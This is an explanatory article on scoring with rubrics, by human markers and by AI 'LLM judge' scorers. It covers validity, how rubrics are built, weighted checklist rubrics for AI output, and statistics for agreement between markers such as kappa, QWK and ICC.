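# AI Scoring with Rubrics: Reliability, Validity and the Risk of Over-Standardisation

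## What a rubric is, and what reliability and validity mean

A rubric is a scoring guide for work that has no single right answer, such as an essay, a speech or a science project. Teachers use rubrics to mark coursework, and examination boards use them to bring large numbers of markers to a common standard. More recently, AI developers have begun using them to compare systems and train new ones. The word comes from *ruber*, Latin for red. In the fifteenth century it meant the headings of a book, because monks began each major section with a large red letter. In the later twentieth century, measurement specialists who scored student compositions began using it for their marking rules.

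The testing specialist James Popham divided the rubric into three parts in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997). The *criteria* are the qualities on which the marker judges the work, such as organisation or word choice. The *level descriptors* describe what work at each level of a criterion looks like, so a criterion with four levels has four descriptions. The *scoring rule* turns the marker's judgements into a score.

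Many people use the word more loosely. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, an American testing organisation, defines a rubric as a set of rules for scoring responses, and ETS's guidelines for its own test developers extend the term to any framework for evaluating a response. (A *response* is the piece of work being scored, such as an essay, a short answer or a presentation.) On the loose definition, a bare scale from 1 to 5 is a rubric, but it leaves each marker to decide what a 4 looks like, which level descriptors are meant to specify.

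### Analytic and holistic rubrics

An *analytic rubric* scores each criterion separately. A *holistic rubric* gives one overall score, and the marker weighs all the criteria together to reach it. Suppose a class of fifteen-year-olds writes an essay on whether their town should close its main street to cars. An analytic rubric for that essay could look like this:

| Criterion | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
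|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | States a view without reasons | Gives reasons but answers no objection | Gives reasons and answers an objection |
| Evidence | Offers no facts or examples | Offers facts or examples that support some of the reasons | Supports every reason with facts or examples |
| Organisation | Ideas follow no clear order | Order is clear within paragraphs but not between them | Each paragraph builds on the one before |

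The scoring rule is to add up the points, so totals run from 3 to 9. A holistic rubric for the same essay could have three levels in all:

- **3:** A convincing case. Reasons, evidence and order work together, and a doubtful reader would have something to think about.
- **2:** A case that a reader can follow, with clear gaps in its reasons, evidence or order.
- **1:** Little or no case for any view.

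The marker picks the level that fits best, and that is the whole of the scoring rule.

Suppose one student, Amira, deals with the obvious objection about deliveries to shops and moves smoothly from point to point, but offers no facts. She gets 3 for argument, 1 for evidence and 3 for organisation, a total of 7. Another student, Ben, supports every reason with traffic counts and accident figures, but ignores the objection and jumps about between paragraphs. He gets 2, 3 and 2, which also makes 7. If the teacher decides to count evidence twice, Amira has 8 points out of 12 and Ben has 10, although the judgements of both essays are unchanged. Under the holistic rubric both would probably get a 2, and neither could learn from that number alone what to work on. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* describes analytic rubrics as better for feedback and holistic rubrics as better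 for grading, since the marker then has only one decision to make.

Separate scores are useful only if they record separate judgements. A marker who enjoys Amira's fluent prose may give her a 3 for evidence as well, without noticing that her essay contains none. This is the *halo effect*, the tendency of separate criterion scores to follow one overall impression. When the effect is strong, an analytic rubric is in practice a holistic one. The alpha coefficient, a common statistic, rises when scores on different parts of a test move together, and people usually take a high value as a sign of reliability. ETS points out that when the ratings are supposed to measure different qualities, a high value can just as well indicate a halo effect.

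### Construct, reliability and validity

The *construct* is the ability or quality that a score is supposed to measure. For the street essay, it might be the ability to argue a case in writing, command of written English, or knowledge of local transport. A rubric that suits one of these will suit the others badly. The essay itself doesn't determine which one to measure, so whoever commissions the scoring has to choose.

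*Reliability* is the consistency of scores across markers, occasions or repeated runs. If one teacher gives Ben's essay a 7 and another gives it a 4, his result depends on who marks it. A single teacher can also be inconsistent, marking more harshly late on a Friday than on Monday morning. The US National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* has a separate entry for this kind of inconsistency. Scores can also vary with the task, because a student who argues well about traffic may argue poorly about school uniforms, and one essay cannot reveal that difference. Each kind of consistency has its own statistics, and a high figure for one does not guarantee a high figure for the others.

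*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning and use that people give to a score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the most influential modern account, the psychologist Samuel Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. Amira's 7 may be fair evidence that she can argue in writing but poor evidence that she belongs in an advanced history class. Each claim needs its own support, even though the essay, rubric and score are the same. Specialists call the full case for such a claim a validity argument.

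Messick applied the same thinking to scoring rules, arguing that the way a rubric combines its parts should match the way the parts of the construct fit together. One of his examples is a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. A simple total lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, and he asked whether a minimum for each skill might place students better. The same problem arises with the street essay. Anyone who thinks an argument without evidence is hardly an argument at all should not add Amira's three scores together, because a total lets other strengths make up for missing evidence.

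He also counted the social consequences of using a score as part of its validity, and some measurement specialists objected that this makes the concept cover too much. But he held that a harmful consequence counts against validity only when it comes from a fault in the measurement. If the score is sound, an unwelcome result is a problem for policy.

A score can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a school scores the street essays by counting words. Any two people who count carefully will get the same number, today or next year, so reliability is close to perfect. But validity is low, because the number is nearly useless as a measure of the ability to argue a case.

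The education researcher Pamela Moss asked in the title of an article whether there can be validity without reliability. Robert Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that it depends on what one means by reliability. He argued that there can be if the word means only certain coefficients, such as the correlation between two raters' scores, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the conclusion someone wants to draw. Two examiners with different expertise may give the same dissertation different marks, and their written reasons, read together, may still be a better basis for a decision than two matching marks would have been. Low agreement in such a case is a reason to look at why the examiners differ.

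### Two threats to validity

Messick named two main ways a score can fail to mean what people take it to mean, and he thought every assessment had both to some degree.

*Construct under-representation* occurs when the score leaves out part of the construct. For example, if a driving test takes place entirely in an empty car park, the examiner may score steering, braking and parking carefully, but the score won't reflect the ability to cope with other traffic, which is part of being able to drive. In a rubric, the missing part is often a criterion that nobody wrote down. If the teacher deletes the row for evidence from the street rubric, Amira gets full marks for an essay that contains no facts.

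*Construct-irrelevant variance* occurs when the score varies with something outside the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with needlessly difficult reading passages, where students who know the subject but read poorly get scores that are too low. Scores can also be too high, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test or a musician is given a well-practised piece in a sight-reading exam. With essays, length is the factor most often suspected. If markers give longer essays higher scores regardless of content, part of each score measures stamina.

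Messick's definition describes the irrelevant part as excess *reliable* variance, which means that markers can be consistent in rewarding the wrong thing. If every marker favours long essays to the same extent, they will agree very well, and no check on their agreement will expose the fault.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Messick gave the example of a student's skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge. But the American association of mathematics teachers had defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", that included communication, so a test of that construct would be incomplete without it. Similarly, spelling should count towards the score for the street essay if the teacher wants to measure written English, but not if the teacher wants to measure argument.

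### Standardisation and over-standardisation

*Standardisation* means fixing the criteria, wording and procedure so that every response is scored in the same way. The main argument for it is fairness, since two students who hand in equally good work should get the same score, whoever marks it. ETS distinguishes subjective scoring, which requires the scorer's judgement, from objective scoring, in which a response gets the same score whoever scores it. Rubric scoring is subjective to begin with, but each added rule makes it somewhat more objective. Popham, in his article for ASCD, observed that markers are generally more likely to agree when the rules are more detailed and constraining. But he advised teachers to choose a rubric that improves teaching over one on which scorers agree, if they had to choose.

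His advice was about teaching, but the problem also affects measurement. Suppose the markers of the street essay keep disagreeing about evidence because one thinks Ben's accident figures are relevant and another does not. The school could end the disagreement by replacing the descriptor for 3 points with "includes at least three statistics". But then a student with three irrelevant statistics would get full marks, while a student who built a case on one decisive figure would not. This is *over-standardisation*, which means standardisation carried so far that the score measures less of the construct.

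Standardising scoring makes it less valid when a rule replaces a judgement that the score was meant to capture. But greater reliability does not in itself reduce validity. In ASCD's *What's Valid?*, Popham responds to a teacher who had heard that a test becomes less valid as it becomes more reliable. He says that this is untrue, and so is the reverse. Much standardisation does no harm. For example, hiding students' names from markers, or giving them all the same version of the rubric, removes noise without changing the construct being measured.

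Some of the disagreement over where that point lies is about values. In *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing*, the Australian researchers Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998) describe two value systems. One relies on standardisation and statistical test theory to secure the quality of scores, while the other relies on the judgement of people who interpret the work using what they know about its setting. They argued that assessment needs both, and that contextual judgement should have a larger role than it had in the past.

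### What an AI scorer does

An *AI scorer* is a language model that is given a rubric and a response and returns scores. Researchers also call it an "LLM judge" or an "autorater". Its prompt is a single text that normally contains the task the student or system had to do, the rubric, the response, and instructions on how to format the output. Some prompts also include a model answer or a few responses that *human markers* have already scored. The AI scorer returns text containing a score for each criterion, or one overall score if the rubric is holistic, often with a sentence or two of explanation. An ordinary program can then extract the numbers and apply the scoring rule. For Amira's essay, the AI scorer would return three numbers and the program would add them.

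Whoever sets up an AI scorer has to make choices that have no exact counterpart with human markers. The model can score all the criteria in one request, which risks a halo effect, or score each in a separate request. It can also score the same response several times, since language models usually choose words partly at random and a second run may produce a different score. Changing the model, or a few words in the prompt, changes the scoring procedure. If all of this stays fixed, the same model scores every response with the same instructions, and in that sense AI scoring is about as standardised as scoring gets, though this doesn't show that it measures the construct.

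Scoring by computer is decades older than language models. The researcher Ellis Page argued in 1966 that computers could grade essays, and commercial programs were doing so by the end of the 1990s. Those programs typically measured surface features such as length and used a statistical model to predict the score a human would give. A language model can instead work from the wording of the rubric.

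AI scorers are mainly used to score student work and the output of AI systems. For student work, the result may be a grade, feedback on a draft, or a second opinion beside a human marker's. For AI output, a developer who wants to know whether a new model gives better medical advice than the old one can write a rubric for good medical advice, collect answers from both models, and have an AI scorer score far more of them than a panel of doctors could. Developers also use the scores as a reward in training, which adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Rubrics for AI output are often long lists of criteria with only two levels each, met or not met.

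The vocabulary of educational testing can be applied to scoring language models' answers with little difficulty. Messick meant his principles to cover any way of observing and recording consistent behaviour, and he listed the quality of artistic products among the things a score can describe. He also noted that a portfolio of student work supports conclusions about both the work and the student who made it. Similarly, a language model's answers support conclusions about both the answers and the model. A user with a medical question cares about the answer they received, while the developer wants to know how well the model will answer new questions. A score that accurately describes one answer may be weak evidence of how the model will do on others.

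## How an analytic rubric is built

Few people write a rubric from scratch. McKeown and Lenarcic Biss (2018), in *HEQCO’s Guide to Developing Valid and Reliable Rubrics*, a handbook from Ontario's higher education council, recommend first looking for a tested rubric in the same subject. Ragupathi and Lee (2020), in *Beyond Fairness and Consistency in Grading*, agree but warn against using a borrowed rubric unchanged, and suggest keeping its criteria while rewriting its level descriptors for the new assignment. The borrowed criteria still may not suit that assignment, because they reflect someone else's decision about what to measure.

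### Stating the construct and choosing criteria

The teacher who sets the street essay should therefore begin with a sentence that names the construct, such as "the ability to argue a case in writing". McKeown and Lenarcic Biss add two decisions: whether to score the finished product or the process behind it, and whether the scores will describe individual students or a whole population. A rubric detailed enough to help one student improve may not be technically good enough for large-scale use. A teacher who skips this step will probably end up with criteria for whatever is easiest to notice on the page, such as spelling and layout.

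Each criterion should cover a different part of the construct. In *How good is your rubric?*, a checklist drawn from research on university marking, Santos (2026) recommends three to six criteria, each tied to something the course set out to teach. Too few criteria leave out part of the construct, while too many start to overlap and give markers more to keep in mind. If the street rubric had separate rows for evidence and use of sources, Amira would lose points twice for the same missing facts, and evidence would count double without anyone having decided that it should.

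Students can help at this stage. Ragupathi and Lee describe how the education researcher Heidi Andrade discusses strong and weak work with her class, asks the students to suggest criteria, drafts a rubric from their list and invites comments on the draft.

### Surface and substantive criteria

To score the use of sources, the teacher could write the criterion as "has three sources" or as "uses a variety of relevant, credible sources". The education researcher Susan Brookhart uses this pair to distinguish *surface criteria*, which check whether a student followed directions, from *substantive criteria*, which describe the quality of the work. Ragupathi and Lee quote her warning that poor rubrics can "misdirect student efforts and mis-measure learning".

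Markers agree more easily on the surface criterion because it requires almost no judgement. Two people who count the sources in an essay will nearly always reach the same number. The substantive criterion requires them to decide whether each source is relevant and trustworthy and whether the set is varied enough, and careful markers can differ on all of that. A school that chose between the two criteria by agreement alone would therefore choose the worse one.

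People who build AI scorers sometimes prefer descriptors that count things. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper about software for scoring with language models, recommends descriptors like "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources", because a scorer can observe whether they are true. It advises against "demonstrates excellent research", which leaves the scorer to decide what counts as excellent. Brookhart also wants descriptions in place of words like "excellent", but disagrees about counting. Requiring peer-reviewed sources does bring in some quality, since referees have already judged them, but it doesn't test whether they are relevant. A count is a reasonable minimum for an essay to meet before the marker considers quality, but a poor description of the top level.

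### Generic and task-specific rubrics

A rubric can be a *generic rubric*, which covers a family of tasks, or a *task-specific rubric*, which covers one. The generic descriptor "Supports every reason with facts or examples" could apply to any argumentative essay. A task-specific descriptor for the street essay might list the evidence a good answer should contain, such as traffic counts, accident figures or the takings of shops in towns that have closed a street.

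The list leaves markers less to interpret. According to McKeown and Lenarcic Biss, when markers have had too little training, generic rubrics tend to be less reliable than ones written for the context. A research review that Ragupathi and Lee quote also concluded that rubrics make scoring more reliable, especially when they are analytic, topic-specific and backed by examples or training.

Teachers can't show students task-specific descriptors in advance without giving away the answers, and they have to write new ones for every assignment. These descriptors also work badly for good answers that nobody foresaw. If a student finds real evidence by interviewing ten shopkeepers, a marker who sticks to the listed answers will give no credit for it. A generic descriptor allows the marker to credit the interviews, but markers will disagree more about how much they are worth.

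### Levels, descriptors and example responses

The usual advice is three to five levels per criterion. Extra levels spread students' scores out more, but only if markers can tell neighbouring levels apart. If they can't, the choice between a 6 and a 7 is close to a guess. Santos also recommends the same number of levels for every criterion, which makes a rubric easier to use but can make it less valid.

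The bottom level needs as much care as the top. Every row of the street rubric starts at 1 point, so a student who hands in a blank page gets 3 out of 9. McKeown and Lenarcic Biss warn that without a minimum for a pass, markers may pass students who did not attempt the work. One rubric they reproduce has two levels at the bottom, one for too little work to assess and one for work that shows a basic misunderstanding.

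The most common shortcut in writing level descriptors is to write one good sentence and vary the adverb. Santos gives the example of "clearly identifies", "identifies" and "partly identifies", which leaves markers to decide for themselves what counts as clear. She checked 79 publicly available rubrics against 12 quality criteria, and they met 9.2 on average. The three most frequent faults were weak differences between levels, descriptors that list what the work lacks, and the absence of a stated rule for combining the scores.

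A descriptor can also introduce a new quality partway up the scale. If the top level for organisation read "each paragraph builds on the one before, in lively prose", no level would fit an essay that is perfectly ordered but dull. Each row should describe different degrees of a single quality. Ragupathi and Lee suggest looking for wording in teachers' comments on earlier assignments, because teachers tend to write similar comments on work of a similar standard.

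Descriptions alone rarely make clear what a level means, so rubric writers add example responses, often called *anchor papers*. In the US national assessment of school pupils, each scorer gets a packet with the task, the scoring guide, anchor papers, practice sets and qualifying sets, according to *Training Packets*, a guide from the federal education statistics agency, NCES.

The choice of anchors can change the standard even when the rubric's wording stays the same. *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* describes an experiment in which scorers marked a set of writing samples once with anchors from one school grade and once with anchors from three grades. The range of grades might matter because a strong essay by a younger child looks average beside a top anchor written by one of the oldest pupils. If the anchors all resemble each other, markers may start to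 reward essays for resembling them.

### Setting the weights

A *weight* is the number by which a marker multiplies a criterion's score before adding it to the total. A rubric without explicit weights still weights its criteria implicitly, because every point counts the same and a criterion with five levels can contribute more to the total than one with three.

Take two responses scored from 1 to 4 on three criteria. Response A gets 4, 4 and 1. Response B gets 3, 3 and 3. The order in which they finish depends on the scoring rule:

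| Scoring rule | A (4, 4, 1) | B (3, 3, 3) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| Third criterion counts double | 10 | 12 | B |
| First criterion counts double | 13 | 12 | A |
| Lowest of the three scores | 1 | 3 | B |

If the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, A's total minus B's is w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃. So A wins when the third weight is smaller than the average of the other two, and B wins when it is larger. People can agree on all six scores and still disagree about the winner, so studying the two responses further cannot show which weights are right.

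This happens because neither response is at least as good as the other on every criterion. A third response with 4, 4 and 3 would score higher than B under any positive weights. Choosing a rule to rank A and B requires a value judgement about how much strength on two criteria should make up for weakness on the third. Taking the lowest score allows no such compensation, and setting a minimum for each criterion, like the one Messick considered for algebra skills, would limit it.

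McKeown and Lenarcic Biss advise care when adding scores from different rows, since some rows may matter more to the course. They advise against averaging the scores at all, because each applies only to its own row. But with the same weights, an average puts responses in the same order as a sum, so this objection applies to adding as well. A teacher who fully accepts it would report a separate score for each row and no total, which suits feedback but doesn't help someone who has to award a single grade.

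### Trying the rubric out

Before the rubric is used, several people should score the same samples of old work with it. McKeown and Lenarcic Biss have them meet afterwards to discuss scores that differ by two or more levels, looking for unclear wording and doubtful weights. The rubric's author revises it, asks students whether they understand it, and runs a second trial with a larger group of markers, repeating the cycle until nobody finds anything more to change. The author then checks the rubric's reliability, using new samples if the markers are the same people.

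A trial can make a rubric look better than it is. Colleagues who wrote the rubric together share an understanding that they did not write down, so a vague descriptor may work well for them but not for other markers. Training has a similar effect, so McKeown and Lenarcic Biss advise training the trial markers only if all later markers will get the same training.

Revision can also lead to over-standardisation if the rubric's author settles a disagreement between markers by turning the criterion into a count. It is better to ask first what the markers disagree about. If one of them missed Ben's accident figures, clearer wording may be enough. If they differ over whether the figures prove anything, an example response with an explanation of its score is more likely to help. Ragupathi and Lee treat revision as ongoing, since each new set of assignments can expose a fault in the rubric. However,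 scores from before and after a revision are no longer strictly comparable.

### How AI evaluation changed the form

The yes-or-no lists that developers use to score AI output don't need level descriptors. Each list usually applies to a single question and gives every criterion a number of points. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls these rubrics *atomic* because the scorer decides only whether something is true of the response, not to what degree.

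HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to medical questions, is the model that many later authors follow. Doctors wrote separate criteria for each of its thousands of conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each entry has a criterion, a positive or negative point value and a mark for met or not met. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reprints a question from an emergency doctor whose unit was seeing about 15 cardiac arrests a month. Its rubric has 10 criteria, and one error it covers is the claim that the drug vasopressin should replace epinephrine. A generic criterion such as "medically accurate" would not direct a scorer to that specific error.

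*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same form to "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. Its 101 questions have 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 per question. One person drafted a question and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made final adjustments. This took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question. The writers had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists in them. Some criteria cover things the user never asked for, such as the side effects of a treatment.

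The weights in ResearchRubrics run from −5 to +5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something a response must contain, and −4 or −5 marks a severe error. Smaller weights are for optional qualities and lesser faults. The scorer can also answer "partially satisfied", which counts as half. A program calculates the final score by adding the weights of all the criteria the response meets, including negative ones, and dividing by the sum of the positive weights.

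A rubric of this kind for an AI system's advice on closing the main street could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recommends for or against closing the street and gives a reason | +5 |
| Explains how shops would receive deliveries | +3 |
| Considers access for disabled residents | +2 |
| Cites a traffic figure that does not exist | −4 |

The positive weights add up to 10. A response that makes a recommendation, deals with deliveries and invents a traffic figure gets (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ 10, or 0.4. A response that covers deliveries and access but never makes a recommendation gets 0.5. In a weighted sum, points from other criteria can make up for failing a criterion labelled mandatory. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that an overall score of 60% can mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or just a lack of polish, so they report failures on mandatory and optional criteria separately.

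Penalties can push a response's total below zero, and benchmarks handle this differently. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that summarise clinical evidence, gives any such response zero. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal and financial advice, averages the scores first and replaces the average with zero if it is negative. Both papers say they follow HealthBench. For two responses with scores of 0.8 and −0.4, the first method gives an average of 0.4 and the second gives 0.2. Under the first method, further errors do not lower the score of a response that is already at zero.

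Some authors avoid penalties. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to rewrite each flaw as a desirable quality. The last row of the street rubric would become "every traffic figure is real". This rewording changes the scores. An empty response contains no false figures, so it meets the new criterion and earns 4 points out of 14 instead of none.

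The people who write such lists follow rules much like those for school rubrics. Akyürek and colleagues had 182 professionals write 10 to 30 criteria for each of 1,100 tasks. Each criterion had to test one thing, contain everything the scorer needs, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on the answer. The criteria could not penalise the same mistake twice. The writers placed each criterion in one of six bands, from critically important to critically detrimental, before choosing a number from −10 to +10. Other experts later accepted 93.9% of the criteria. This is good evidence that few of the criteria were wrong, but weak evidence that none were missing, because a reviewer checking a list item by item may not notice what it leaves out.

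Rubric designers must also decide how many criteria to use. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, uses 30 per case, a number chosen after a pilot in which short lists missed core content and long ones spread the score over minor details. Some of its criteria apply to every case and others were written for one patient, a compromise between a generic and a task-specific rubric. Adding criteria can also change the weights without anyone noticing. If the street rubric split deliveries into three criteria, for times, routes and parking, at 3 points each, deliveries would be worth 9 points while the recommendation would still be worth 5.

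*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another, and proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines instead. Guidelines can supply better reasons for a criterion, but someone still has to decide how many points a missed warning is worth compared with a missed diagnosis. Scoring also requires judgement, even when each criterion has a yes-or-no answer. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion that remains too vague to apply without another judge. To answer yes or no, the scorer has to decide how much certainty is too much.

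### The options in Autorubric

Rao and Callison-Burch built the free software Autorubric so that developers would not have to program these choices again each time. Its rubrics can combine three types of criterion. A *binary* criterion is met or unmet. An *ordinal* criterion has ordered levels, like the rows of a school rubric. A *nominal* criterion has unordered categories, such as "factual", "logical" and "none" for a response's main error.

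For the ordinal and nominal types, the rubric writer gives every option a value from 0 to 1. When a teacher adds up scores of 4, 4 and 1 on a school rubric, the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 4, though this assumption is usually left unstated. In Autorubric, the rubric writer could instead give four levels the values 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1 if getting past the lowest level matters most.

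By default, the software sends each criterion to the AI scorer in a separate request, to limit the halo effect. Weights can be positive or negative, and the final score always lies between 0 and 1. If a rubric contains only penalties, there are no positive points to divide by, so the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault.

The scorer may also answer "cannot assess". The standard instructions allow this only in cases such as a missing attachment or garbled text, not when the response fails the criterion. The author then chooses one of four ways to treat this answer. SKIP drops the criterion from the calculation, ZERO gives it no points, PARTIAL gives it a share of the points, and FAIL counts it as a failure.

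Suppose a scan of a student's essay is missing its last page. The rubric has three binary criteria of equal weight. The essay meets the first two, and the scorer answers "cannot assess" on the third, which concerns the conclusion. SKIP leaves that criterion out and gives 2 out of 2, a perfect score. ZERO gives 2 out of 3, or 0.67. PARTIAL, with half credit, gives 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83. SKIP is the default, and it is fair to a student whose page the school lost. But if the student never wrote a conclusion and the scorer wrongly answers "cannot assess", SKIP gives the unfinished essay a perfect score.

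## How consistency is measured, and how consistent human markers are

A rubric is mainly meant to help different people reach similar scores. Two teachers can check this by marking the same street essays without conferring and then comparing the results, but "similar" can mean several things. The researcher Steven Stemler sorts the available statistics into three families. *Consensus* estimates show whether markers give the same score. *Consistency* estimates show whether they rank the responses in the same order, even if one marker is harsher throughout. *Measurement* estimates combine all the scores to work out how good each response is and how harsh each marker is. Many papers report a single figure, which can look excellent even when another from the same data looks terrible.

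### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Exact agreement* is the share of responses to which two markers give the same score. *Adjacent agreement* also counts scores one level apart, which makes agreement on short scales look better than it is. On a rubric row with three levels, two markers choosing at random would be within one level of each other seven times out of nine.

Luck inflates exact agreement too, and *Cohen's kappa* tries to remove it:

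kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the markers would match if each kept their own mix of scores but handed them out at random. Kappa is 1 when the markers always match, 0 when they match as often as chance would produce, and negative when they match less often.

Suppose two markers each decide whether the essays in two sets of 100 answer an objection. They disagree about 16 essays in each set.

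| | Both say yes | Both say no | They differ | Exact agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Mostly good set | 82 | 2 | 16 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |

In the mostly good set, each marker says yes to 90 essays, so they would agree on 82% by luck alone. The same scores therefore give high agreement but a very low kappa, which statisticians call the *kappa paradox*. The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which essays fail, not a fault in the formula. The markers agreed on only two essays that fail the criterion and disputed sixteen, so a "no" from either of them deserves little trust. This doesn't show that the markers are careless, though, because they may have had very few weak essays to find.

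In *Assessing Writing Constructs*, Ross and LeGrand (2017) examined the scoring of 1,315 portfolios of undergraduate writing at the University of Pennsylvania. The student's instructor and an outside reader scored each portfolio, and the readers came from 24 disciplines. Scores were identical or adjacent for more than 90% of portfolios and identical for less than 70%, yet kappa was very low. Ross and LeGrand suspect the kappa paradox, in which kappa can be low even when agreement is high. They also ask whether exact agreement is the right goal for feedback on a complex set of documents.

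Exact agreement can also be high even when a scorer misses most cases in a rare category. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested an AI scorer on whether chatbot answers were too short, too long or about right, it matched the reference labels 81% of the time but caught only 14% of the answers that were too long. This is a good reason to publish a table showing how often each AI label was given for each reference label, which would make such errors easy to see.

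### A scorer who is always one point too low

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 1 against a 2 counts as much as a 1 against a 4. For criteria with ordered levels, researchers therefore often use *quadratic weighted kappa*, or QWK, which squares the distance between the scores:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference observed) ÷ (average squared difference expected by chance)

Take 3,000 essays. A human marker gives a third of them 2 points, a third 3 and a third 4. An AI scorer always gives one point less, so its scores are 1, 2 and 3. The observed squared difference is 1 for every essay. For the chance figure, pair each human score with each AI score:

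| | AI gives 1 | AI gives 2 | AI gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human gives 2** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Human gives 3** | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Human gives 4** | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The nine squared differences add up to 21, and all nine pairings are equally likely, so the average is 21/9, or 7/3. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/(7/3), which is 0.57. The other common statistics give very different answers for the same essays:

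| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0 |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.45 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.57 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.57 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 1 |

Which of them matters depends on how the scores are used. If the school wants to pick the best essays for a prize, this AI scorer is as good as the human. But if the pass mark is 3 points, the AI scorer fails half of the students whom the human would pass.

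*Rank correlation* compares only the order in which two markers place the responses. Spearman's version converts each marker's scores to ranks. When there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n³ − n), where d is the difference between a response's two ranks and n is the number of responses. Rubric scores produce many ties, so software usually gives tied responses their average rank and calculates an ordinary correlation between the ranks. Neither method shows whether one marker is more severe than the other. Ordinary correlation between the scores does not show this either, because it measures each score from that marker's own average. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) make this point in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* and consider ordinary correlation unsuitable when a score should show whether a student has met a standard.

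The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses:

ICC = variance between responses ÷ (variance between responses + error variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The hard part is choosing what to include in the error. The consistency version leaves out steady differences in severity, so it gives 1 in the example, while the absolute-agreement version includes them. An ICC can also describe either a single score or the average of several, and the average always looks better. For instance, *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.977 for the average of three GPT runs, although two runs gave exactly the same score only 36% of the time. Small differences could easily arise with 21 possible scores, but a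 reader who saw only the 0.977 would not guess how common they were.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It is unrelated to the alpha coefficient that ETS warned about. It works with any number of markers and with missing scores. It also works with yes-or-no, unordered or ordered criteria, because the researcher chooses a rule for measuring the distance between two scores. It pools all markers' scores to calculate the expected disagreement, so it is lower than QWK here. An alpha reported without its distance rule is hard to interpret, because the same scores can give different alphas under different rules.

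QWK, the ICC and correlations all depend on how much the responses vary. If the human scores in the example fell equally on 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the AI scorer still gave one point less every time, QWK would rise from 0.57 to 0.80, even though the scorer would be no more accurate. A researcher can get a better coefficient by adding a few very strong and very weak essays, so readers cannot compare two studies with different mixes of students on QWK alone. Because QWK squares the distances between scores, a single miss by three levels counts as much as nine misses by one.

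It also assumes that the levels are evenly spaced. *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients* notes that rating scales do not strictly meet this assumption unless neighbouring numbers are known to be equally far apart, and nobody knows whether that is true of the three levels of the street rubric.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend choosing the statistic to suit the criterion. They use unweighted kappa for yes-or-no and unordered criteria and QWK for ordered ones, and they warn against ranking criteria by values calculated with different formulas. On four ordered criteria, their AI scorer matched the reference label exactly 38 to 58% of the time but came within one level 85 to 93% of the time. Either range on its own would be misleading. For a rubric with ordered levels, a sensible minimum is to report exact agreement, QWK and the difference between the markers' average scores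 separately for each criterion.

### Splitting up the variance

All these figures describe a disagreement without saying where it comes from. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance in scores among its sources. In the fullest design, every student does several tasks and several markers score all of them. A school that did this with two essay questions, one on traffic and one on school uniforms, might find the following:

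| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.0 | Some students argue better than others |
| Tasks | 0.5 | One question is harder for everyone |
| Markers | 0.5 | One marker is harsher with everyone |
| Student and task together | 2.0 | A student does better on traffic than on uniforms |
| Student and marker together | 0.5 | A marker warms to one student's style |
| Everything else | 2.5 | Slips, moods and finer combinations |

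The total is 10, so the student's general ability accounts for 4/10, or 0.40, of the variance in single scores on single essays. If the school only wants to rank students who all answered the same question for the same marker, the marker's harshness and the question's difficulty affect everyone equally. They drop out of the total, and the figure rises to 4/9, or 0.44.

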